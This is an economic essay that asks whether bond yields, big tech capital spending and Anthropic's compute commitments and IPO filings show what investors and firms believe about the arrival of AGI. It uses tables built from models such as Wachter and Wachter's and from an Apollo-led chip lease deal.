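Because interest rates have many causes, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at how bond yields changed around AI news in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the models had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, yields on US government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall tended to begin before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

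To separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. In one forecast, volunteers predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding test of human-like conversation, show general skill with robots and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 cases where the date moved earlier.

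Bond yields move every day, so their movements around only thirty model releases could be due to chance. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and checked how often yields moved as much around those dates. In another test, they kept the real release dates but shifted the yield record backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if model releases had no effect, corrected for testing many kinds of bond.

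| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Shifted yields, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted yields, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| AGI date moved earlier (17) | 0.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| AGI date moved later (13) | 98% | 100% | 74% | 100% |

Chance is thus an unlikely explanation for the result over 15 days each side of a release, but the 30-day result is less convincing. In the 15-day window, the releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier by the most also tended to have the largest falls in yields, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds. In the 30-day window, the corrected test shows no significant correlation.

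The results remain statistically significant when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any single date, but not when they leave out some combinations of two or three. The release of GPT-4 and the first Claude model on 14 March 2023 is especially hard to interpret because Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier, giving investors other reasons to want safe bonds. More than half of the dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap.

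The size of the effect is also hard to believe if bonds are a straightforward guide to expected growth. In a standard model, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, the total is almost 1.5 points, or about three quarters of a normal growth rate of 2%. Alternatively, the releases could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points in total, where an extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Investors must then have put that chance at 2.9% a year or more before the releases, which is more than 50% over 30 years.

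Andrews and Farboodi found evidence that changing expectations of extreme outcomes were not the only cause of the movement in bond yields. Money would be worthless to investors after an extreme outcome, so a change in the probability of one should affect ordinary government bonds and inflation-linked ones in the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones. Share prices help little in identifying the cause, because neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's stock moved in a clearly unusual way around the releases.

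### Open models and the opposite result

Nearly all of those releases were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated an earlier version of the study with open-weight models included. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed models and rose by about the same amount around the 23 open ones. For all 47 models combined, the effect was close to zero.

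It would be odd for a model's licence to matter so much if investors were simply responding to progress towards AGI. Open models were usually less advanced, but Björkegren found no meaningful link between the change in yields and a model's performance or its distance from the best one available. Metaculus dates moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases. He also did not find that yields depended on whether those dates moved earlier or later. This fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's main result, although the two samples differ.

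Open models may affect yields through prices and borrowing. Björkegren cites research that open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability, so more of the gain may go to customers and less to a few technology companies. More firms might also borrow to build their own computing systems. But the rise in yields around open model releases is the weaker half of the finding, because in some of his tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Release dates might also coincide with other news.

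### How good news about AI could lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several ways in which yields could fall even though investors expect AI to make the economy grow faster.

If the gains from AI are unequal, making shareholders richer while other people fear for their wages, those who are worried will put more money into safe bonds and yields will fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of such a model by the economist Caleb Maresca. In the model's main version, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

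A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reported the opposite result. In its model, households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more of the automated labour, and expecting this raises interest rates well before the AI exists. Both models include unequal gains from AI. An investor who wants to estimate the chance of AGI from a bond yield would first have to decide which model is right to know whether a fall in yields is evidence that AGI is more or less likely.

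A glut of saving could also lower yields, as in Caballero's model, where AI makes rich people richer and they save more of their income. Yields could then fall while nearly everyone expects to be better off.

Faster growth could also lower bond yields by making government debt safer, since it brings in more tax and investors may worry less about the government's ability to pay. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two percentage points of extra growth a year would cut American public debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65% over 30 years. They estimate that this might offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in interest rates. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of insurance against an American government default, which should have fallen if safer debt were the main cause of lower yields.

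PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from one of the world's largest bond managers, attributes about half of the fall in yields to a lower term premium, the extra yield investors demand for tying up their money for a long time. This suggests that a good part of the fall did not come from lower expectations of future interest rates, and is therefore weak evidence about expected growth.

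None of these explanations accounts for yields not rising around the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. Forecasters' average probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by half a percentage point around the 13 releases that pushed the Metaculus date later, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of these changes came from 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 forecasters already put the probability above 95%.

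Interest rates have nevertheless risen a good deal this decade. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, examined US estimates of the natural rate of interest, which is the real short-term rate once temporary shocks have passed. These estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Four of them fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government budgets explains about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and news from the Federal Reserve's meetings explains none of it. The rest is unexplained, though investors may have responded to AI news outside those windows.

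Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest by increasing investment and reducing saving. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

### Inferring a boom from spending

Company spending has the advantage that most of it comes from businesses that know AI well. Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI equipment must have become to make the five biggest spenders' capex worthwhile. They work it out as follows:

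1. The companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and this spending only replaced it, they owned $620 billion of equipment.
2. They will spend about $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, on the forecasts available in June.
3. Some of that replaces old equipment. The rest is enough to expand the total to about 2.7 times its old size, or $1,669 billion.
4. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, so productivity must also have risen about 2.7 times.

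Almost half of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027. If spending that year only matched the June forecast for 2026, the implied boom would be about 2.4 times. But part of the $155 billion paid for things like warehouses, so the companies started with less AI equipment than the model assumes. Correcting for this makes the implied boom larger.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that another boom of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030.

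| Further booms | Chance | AI's share of output afterwards | Added to GDP | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The 50% is a modeling assumption, not an estimate from the spending data. The model attributes all capex up to 2027 to a boom that has already happened, and sets the chance of another close to zero until 2028. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter says that "nobody knows" what comes next, and that a coin flip is the best way to model that. The 50% therefore doesn't measure what the companies themselves believe.

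Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, recommends the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and treats the others as unlikely extremes. But the others have a combined probability of 75% in the model, and the spending data can't show whether the newsletter or the coin flip is more accurate.

In the moderate scenario, investment falls to $441 billion a year, a little over half of what the five companies plan to spend in 2026, even though the original boom was real and the spending paid off. Once the companies have caught up with the boom, they only need to replace equipment as it wears out. Firms that sell chips or build data centres could therefore lose nearly half their orders.

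### What another boom would justify

In the model, a company keeps adding equipment until the expected income from one more dollar's worth only just covers depreciation and the return investors require. The amount it wants is proportional to

[(1 − *p*) + *p* · exp((1 − *a*)*x*)]^(1/(1 − *a*)),

where *p* is the chance of a boom next year, *a* is capital's share in production and *x* is the natural logarithm of the boom's size. Wachter and Wachter set *a* at 1/3, and a boom of about 2.7 times gives an *x* of 0.99. If the boom comes, the same equipment produces 1.93 times as much. A 50% chance of that raises the bracket from 1 to about 1.47, and raising 1.47 to the power of 1.5 gives 1.78. The company therefore wants 78% more equipment than if it expected no boom.

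This boom is far smaller than the one AGI would bring. As Wachter explained on the call for The Capitol Forum, it applies to AI capital, not the whole economy, and AI accounted for only about 3% of output before the boom. Without further booms, it affects yearly growth about as much as the information technology boom of the 1990s did. The model leaves out any benefit to other industries from cheaper AI, so the true effect on GDP could be larger.

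Wachter and Wachter also estimate what it would take to match Amodei's "country of geniuses". They treat it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the AI sector's output at the end of 2027 and would take roughly three further booms, one more than the model's most extreme scenario allows by 2030. Putting both sizes into the formula gives:

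| Chance of the jump next year | Extra equipment if productivity rises 2.7 times | Extra equipment if it rises 22 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 6% | 8.5% | 68% |
| 20% | 29% | 265% |
| 50% | 78% | 831% |

These are annual chances. The typical LEAP expert's 6% over five years is about 1.2% a year, while Amodei's odds imply about 21% a year. The expert's odds justify less than 2% more equipment for an ordinary AI boom. For a 22-fold jump, they justify around 13% more, but only if the equipment is running when the jump happens and the owner keeps the usual share of the gain. A low chance of AGI can therefore justify a modest amount of extra building, but it can't explain why the five companies now spend about five times as much as in 2022.

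### Other reasons to spend

Companies might be wrong. Wachter and Wachter accept that their method measures the boom managers expect, and they mention the fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s, which companies laid far ahead of demand. On the conference call, Wachter said the companies' earnings would have to rise roughly in line with productivity to justify the investment. She expects the gains to be real, though perhaps not by 2030.

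A race could also make the boom look larger than it is, because each company may build for customers that only one of them can win. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. All five figures are large, so the spending still implies a boom even if the companies are racing. However, the test doesn't check whether the companies' expectations are compatible, and they aren't, because only one company can be the sole survivor. Oracle's figure probably reflects its small starting point more than unusual confidence in AI, since it spent only $5 billion in 2022 and has since moved into a much larger business.

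Cautious managers, on the other hand, may build less than they should, and a company with little competition might hold back capacity to keep prices high. Wachter and Wachter point out that in either case the true boom would be larger than their estimate.

Ordinary demand can also raise capex without any belief in AGI, and perhaps without a productivity boom. Customers might be moving work from their own computers to the cloud, or a shortage might have raised rents for a few years. The model treats any extra capex as evidence of higher productivity, so it can't distinguish these cases from an advance in AI.

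### Trying to extract a probability

Suppose an investor tries anyway, starting with the 30-year real yield of 2.75% that Halperin quoted. If investors expect AGI to arrive in five years or not at all, and to bring 30% growth, the implied chance is roughly

1 − exp(−30 × the part of the yield due to AGI).

Nobody can observe what the yield would be without AGI. If it were 2.5%, AGI would account for a quarter of a point and the implied chance would be 7%. The implied chance would be 20% if the yield without AGI were 2%, and 41% if it were 1%. If it were 3%, no positive chance would fit the observed yield. The natural rate has risen by a full point for reasons that Christensen and Rudebusch can't explain, and an error of that size could shift the answer from zero to 26%. The calculation also assumes that AGI raises yields, but Maresca's later model predicts the opposite.

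Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of an AI boom after 2030, but their result depends on uncertain assumptions. The S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1% and a required real return of about 8% together imply that dividends will grow by about 7% a year. If all of that growth comes from booms that each multiply dividends by 2.7, the chance of a boom is about 4% a year. The 8% return assumes that shareholders require five percentage points more than the yield on government bonds. If they require only three, the chance falls below 3%. The calculation also attributes all long-run dividend growth to AI and leaves out share buybacks, through which companies return much of their cash.

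Spending has a similar gap. The same expansion of equipment, to about 2.7 times its old size, could come from different mixtures of past progress and hope:

| Believed chance of another equal boom next year | Boom so far that would justify the same equipment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 times |
| 20% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times |

A company that has seen productivity rise 2.7 times and expects no further rise would build exactly as much as one that has seen productivity rise 1.9 times and sees a 50% chance of another boom. To tell them apart, an investor would need a separate measure of how much AI has already raised productivity.

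Equipment orders for 2028 may help show what companies expect. In Wachter and Wachter's model, companies that expect no further boom would spend only about $420 billion that year, to replace worn-out equipment, while companies that see a 50% chance of another boom would spend $1,715 billion. Real companies can't adjust as quickly as the model's, so the actual difference would be smaller. A sharp fall in orders would still be hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that AGI is near. A large rise would be weaker evidence for such a belief, because ordinary demand could also cause it.

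## Anthropic's computing purchases as a case

Anthropic has provided better evidence than most companies of what it believes about AGI, which spending totals alone can't show. In February 2026 Amodei explained how he used his forecast to decide how much compute to order, and the company had to publish its accounts and contracts before it sold shares in November.

### What Amodei planned to buy

In his interview with Patel, Amodei was confident about the technology, giving even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, but unsure how soon it would earn money. He thought trillions of dollars of revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or possibly as many as five. His main example was medicine. Even if AI invented a cure for every disease, companies would still have to test and manufacture the drugs, and regulators would have to approve them.

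This lag is dangerous because companies have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold in each of the two previous years. Amodei considered what to order for the end of 2027 if revenue kept growing tenfold a year. Revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by then, and Anthropic could use $1 trillion of compute a year, which is a $5 trillion commitment over five years.

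| Revenue growth | Annual revenue, end of 2026 | Annual revenue, end of 2027 | $1 trillion compute bill as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 1 |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | 4 |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10 |

Amodei exaggerated when he told Patel that a company with this bill would go bankrupt even if its revenue reached $800 billion. If that revenue were still growing several-fold a year, it would pass $1 trillion within months, and lenders would probably cover the shortfall.

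The outcome would be much worse if revenue kept growing fivefold through 2028. The company would take in about $620 billion that year and fall $380 billion short before paying any staff. According to thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by June 2026. If growth slowed further, the gap would last for years.

Amodei therefore ordered less computing than Anthropic would need for another year of tenfold growth. He thought the order would cover "pretty strong upside worlds", and that things would have to go badly wrong to put Anthropic in financial trouble. He accepted some risk of having to turn customers away. He also thought Anthropic had more room for error than a consumer company, because business customers are less fickle and its margins are better.

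### Why he didn't buy more

Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with the forecast. He argued that someone who expects a country of geniuses within three years should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest, since people worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year in wages. He added that slow adoption by customers need not matter much, because the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI.

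Amodei first replied that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. That answers the extreme version of the question, but Anthropic could still have tried to buy a larger share of what was available. He then pointed out that if the geniuses arrived a year late, in mid-2028, a company that had bought for the earlier date would already be bankrupt. This is a good argument for Anthropic, which has no other business to support it, but it is less convincing for Google, whose advertising income could carry it through a bad year.

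Amodei also doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion would, because each further gain in research takes much more compute than the last. But by Gan's square-root equation, the larger budget would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Amodei conceded that a rival who bought that much would get "some gain", which could be decisive in a close race.

Finally, he replied that the whole industry is already buying as much computing as Patel would expect. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and would roughly triple that amount each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. This is hard to reconcile with his other arguments, because if a one-year delay would ruin one company with a trillion-dollar order, it would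 also ruin an industry full of such companies. His projection also looks too high compared with the LEAP panel's forecast of 92 gigawatts for all large data centres at the end of 2030.

Patel ended up agreeing with the purchases but not with the reason for them. He thought they suited someone who expects AI to generate trillions of dollars in ten years' time. Amodei rejected that reading and found it hard to imagine that revenue wouldn't reach the trillions before 2030. Patel is right that the purchases alone don't show which forecast is behind them. But Amodei's position is consistent, because by Kelly's reasoning even excellent odds don't justify staking everything.

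### How a forecasting error becomes a profit or a loss

Amodei also described a toy model of an AI company's accounts. The company orders $100 billion of compute for the year before it knows how much customers will want. It plans to use half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half for research. If demand matches the plan, it makes a profit of $50 billion. The table extends his example to other levels of demand:

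| Revenue from customers | Compute used for customers | Compute left for research | Profit, ignoring other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion (as planned) | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

Anthropic can make a large profit because it bought too little compute, which leaves its researchers with less for developing the next model. It can also make a loss in a year when its researchers have more compute than they planned for.

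Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show the same effect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from the amended prospectus that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. The main reason was the cost of compute, which rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That cost therefore grew by about three quarters, while revenue grew by 47%. Observer quotes a software founder who calculates that 4% more revenue would have eliminated the operating loss for the first nine months of the year.

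(Anthropic's net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that is an accounting effect. Investors hold notes that they can exchange for shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.)

The toy model leaves out salaries, partners' fees and other running costs, which took nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. It also holds prices fixed. If a rival forces the company to cut prices by 20% and customers use the same amount of compute, revenue falls from $150 billion to $120 billion and profit from $50 billion to $20 billion. The cut frees no compute for research. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic did cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July. Anthropic told investors that greater efficiency had preserved its margins.

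### From $54.6 billion to $895.4 billion

Anthropic's reported commitments grew about sixteenfold between the end of 2025 and the end of September 2026. The figures in between don't form a single series, because they count different things:

| Date | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $54.6 billion | Computing purchases that Anthropic can't cancel |
| Early 2026 | Over $417 billion | All long-term commitments |
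| End of June 2026 | $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases |
| September draft prospectus | $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners, some of it cancellable |
| October public prospectus | $637 billion to $807 billion | Outsiders' sums of the named contracts |
| End of September, published in November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, by the company's own count |

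The first two amounts come from Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which adds that the $417 billion covers 3.5 gigawatts. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* dates the agreements to 31 December 2025, but Reuters' later date is more plausible because the large Google and Amazon commitments start in April and May 2026.

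CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks down the September total. It lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom. These add up to about $414 billion, the 80% that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic can cancel, and about $20 billion for chips from AMD.

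The Amazon contract is take-or-pay, according to Mint's *Explained*. If Anthropic has spent less than the minimum by April 2036, it must pay the difference, and it can get out only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract.

Anthropic left the total for its computing purchases blank in the October prospectus, so outsiders added up the contracts. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, cites $637 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives $782 billion to $807 billion. The higher estimate includes AMD chips and $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic pays for only if suppliers make it available.

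The November figure is the best one for the total because Anthropic calculated it. The company raised it to $900.9 billion in an amendment on 10 November, with payments running to 2045. Only part of the increase from September's $518 billion is new. The maximum for Musk's company rose by $36 billion and the Microsoft minimum by $13.5 billion. Another part of the increase comes from counting suppliers outside the original six, such as the data-centre firms Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts are worth about $86 billion.

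### The bill for the next twelve months

Whether Anthropic can pay its bills next year depends more on the payments due soon than on the total through 2045. Observer reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $67.8 billion. If sales stopped growing, payments under these contracts would slightly exceed its revenue, leaving nothing for staff or partners.

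| Revenue growth each quarter | Revenue, year to September 2027 | Share taken by payments due |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | 104% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 82% |
| 15% | $97 billion | 73% |
| 25% | $122 billion | 58% |
| 47% (as in the third quarter) | $195 billion | 36% |

If revenue grows by 25% a quarter, the payments would take the same share of it as compute did in the third quarter, when Anthropic made a small loss. This comparison is approximate because payments due differ somewhat from accounting costs, and the company may also rent extra compute at short notice. By 31 October, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion. If that figure counts revenue in the same way as the quarterly accounts, sales were growing by roughly 24% a quarter, close to the 25% it needs.

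Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, including unused bank credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. That would cover the year's payments twice over, without counting the money from the share sale.

Anthropic's customers, however, have committed to little future spending. Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little notice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue as of June. Its minimum purchase commitments on that date were $265.6 billion, so the contracted revenue covered about 4% of them. The company has been offering discounts to customers who agree to multi-year minimums, which would narrow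 the gap.

### If the revenue comes a year late

Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Reaching that from the third quarter's pace would take growth of about 76% a year, or 15% a quarter. That is far below Anthropic's growth so far. It is also well below the three- to tenfold yearly growth that Amodei thought a country of geniuses might bring, so the forecast doesn't seem to depend on AGI by 2028, though demand for Anthropic's products would have to nearly triple in less than two years.

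Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. About $37 billion of that is for Musk's company, under a contract that either side can cancel. Amodei's February test, a revenue forecast that is off by a year, then gives:

| Revenue in 2028 | Share taken by the five contracts | Share without the cancellable one |
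|---|---|---|
| $195 billion (the forecast) | 53% | 34% |
| $111 billion (the same growth, a year late) | 93% | 59% |
| $68 billion (no growth) | 152% | 97% |

If growth is a year late, Anthropic would probably have to cancel the contract with Musk's company, raise more money or both, but it could survive. If growth stops, it would be in serious trouble even if it cancelled the contract. Smaller contracts and the capacity due from 2028 would add to the costs in every row of the table.

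Revenue growth had already slowed when Anthropic published these figures, from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is close to saturation. thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to a run of models weaker than OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up after a new release. The October figure is consistent with either explanation, since growth had neither returned to its old pace nor collapsed.

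### Where the compute goes

Anthropic uses most of its compute for things other than serving paying customers. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to free access to Claude, so at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. These are Tom's Hardware's estimates, because Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool and doesn't publish the split.

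Serving customers is very profitable by itself. Anthropic earned $6.80 for each dollar of compute it used to serve them, compared with $3 in Amodei's toy model. In principle, it could meet a sudden rise in demand by moving chips from research to customers. But Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its latest quarterly revenue, so if it stopped training new models, it would soon have little that customers wanted to buy.

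Anthropic's plan for staying ahead relies on using AI to improve AI. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On that view, research compute is a cost of staying in business whether or not it leads to AGI. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warned investors that models could pass hard-to-detect flaws on to their successors, and that new models might come too fast for it to evaluate them properly.

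Anthropic told investors that it risked having either too little compute or too much. It has consistently had more demand than it could serve, and it expects the availability of compute to be the main limit on the industry's growth. It has to buy capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when it runs short it pays more for short-term supply. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also warned that slower growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default. The company does not expect to keep growing at recent rates.

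### Did Anthropic follow its own rule?

In early 2026, demand exceeded Amodei's cautious plans. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers running into usage limits and outages in April. AI Productivity reports Amodei as saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth and that demand was eight times higher than planned. The implied 80-fold growth must be an annualised pace over a short period, because first-half revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. In May, Anthropic turned to Musk's company for more capacity, although Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" (Fortune, 2026).

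Demand grew faster than either of the two rates from February. Starting from $10 billion in January, tenfold annual growth would have brought annualised revenue to about $68 billion by the end of October, and fivefold growth to about $38 billion. The actual figure was $81 billion. This explains why Amodei bought so much more computing afterwards, but it doesn't show that his rule was wrong, because he had knowingly accepted the risk of buying too little.

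Anthropic has kept to the rule, measured by the yearly bill. The payments due over the next year are about equal to its current annual revenue, whereas the bill in Amodei's fivefold example was four times revenue. The size of the bill is not a change of plan either. In February, Patel suggested that Anthropic might be paying for $100 billion of compute a year by 2027 or 2028, against a market of $200 billion, and Amodei told him that those numbers were too small.

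Anthropic's computing commitments now run far beyond the five years in Amodei's example, with payments due until 2045. They have also grown relative to revenue. At the end of 2025, purchases that Anthropic couldn't cancel came to between five and six times its annualised revenue. Minimum purchases at the end of the following June were 5.7 times annualised second-quarter revenue, so until then they had only kept up with sales, though including the Broadcom leases raises June's ratio to about nine. By the end of September, total commitments were 13 times annualised revenue, but this ratio is not fully comparable with the earlier ones because the total covers more kinds of contract. Whether Anthropic can make the later payments depends less on when AGI arrives than on whether it is still among the leading AI companies in the 2030s.

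In November, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which affects how it uses compute it has already ordered. At the third quarter's rate of spending, all its compute costs about $4.5 billion over six weeks, and the suppliers charge for it whether or not a large training run is under way. Anthropic can give the capacity reserved for that run to customers, smaller experiments or safety research. If customers are still waiting for capacity, the delay could raise profits for a few months, as in the toy model. But since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, a series of such delays would postpone the sales needed to pay for the 2028 contracts.

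## Who loses if AGI comes late

Anthropic rents most of its compute, so other companies buy the chips, put up the buildings and borrow the money. If AI revenue comes later than they expect, their contracts largely determine who loses first.

### A $34.5 billion chip lease

In June 2026, investors led by the investment firm Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed AI chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the deal works. The borrower, a company that exists only for this purpose, buys more than a gigawatt of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so there is always equipment to sell if the payments stop.

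Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, guarantees most of the debt. The lenders form three groups:

| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The proceeds go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom makes up any shortfall on their loans, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders get whatever remains. 董 reports in *标杆“芯片融资”交易* that Apollo's structured-finance arm also put in $800 million as the owner, which it would lose before any lender lost money.

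Suppose Anthropic stops paying after two years. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the company borrowed everything at the start at an average of 6%, made level yearly payments and repaid the senior lenders first. It would still owe $21.9 billion. If all the debt and equity went on chips, they cost $35.3 billion, and the losses depend on how fast their price has fallen:

| Fall in chip price each year | Chips sell for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays |
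|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $22.6 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30% | $17.3 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 50% | $8.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 70% | $3.2 billion | $4.5 billion | $14.2 billion |

The junior lenders lose nothing if the price falls 20% a year and everything if it falls 30% a year. The senior lenders are safe in every row, as long as Broadcom can pay.

Broadcom's promise is least reliable when lenders would need it most. If disappointment about AI left Anthropic unable to pay, other AI companies would probably be short of money too, so used chips would fetch low prices and Broadcom would sell fewer new ones. Broadcom's exposure is also growing. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) describes a second deal for Anthropic in October, with about $43.5 billion of senior debt that Broadcom supports. The rating agency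 Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short time would increase the risk.

### What a lender needs to know

A lender gains nothing extra from AGI, because the most it can receive is its loan plus interest. Take the earlier example of a data centre that costs 100 and brings in 75 without AGI or 500 with it, and suppose that the owner owes lenders 80 in today's money. The lenders collect first:

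| | Lenders can expect | Owner can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 6% chance of AGI | 75.3 | 25.2 |
| 20% chance of AGI | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| 6% chance, but ordinary income is 80 instead of 75 | 80.0 | 25.2 |

Raising the chance of AGI from 6% to 20% more than triples the owner's expected payoff but increases the lenders' by less than 1%. A small rise in ordinary income would help the lenders as much as certainty that AGI will come.

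Lenders therefore care whether Anthropic's customers will keep paying and how much the chips would sell for second-hand. They had limited information about both when they made the first deal. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* reports that investors did not get early access to Anthropic's accounts, and that the growth of chip-backed lending has started a debate about how fast AI chips lose value.

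### Why the yield gap isn't a chance of AGI

The junior lenders get 2.75 percentage points more interest a year than the A2 lenders. If the junior lenders wanted the same average return as the A2 lenders, that gap would imply about a 12% chance of default over five years if they expected to lose everything in a default, and about 23% if they expected to recover half.

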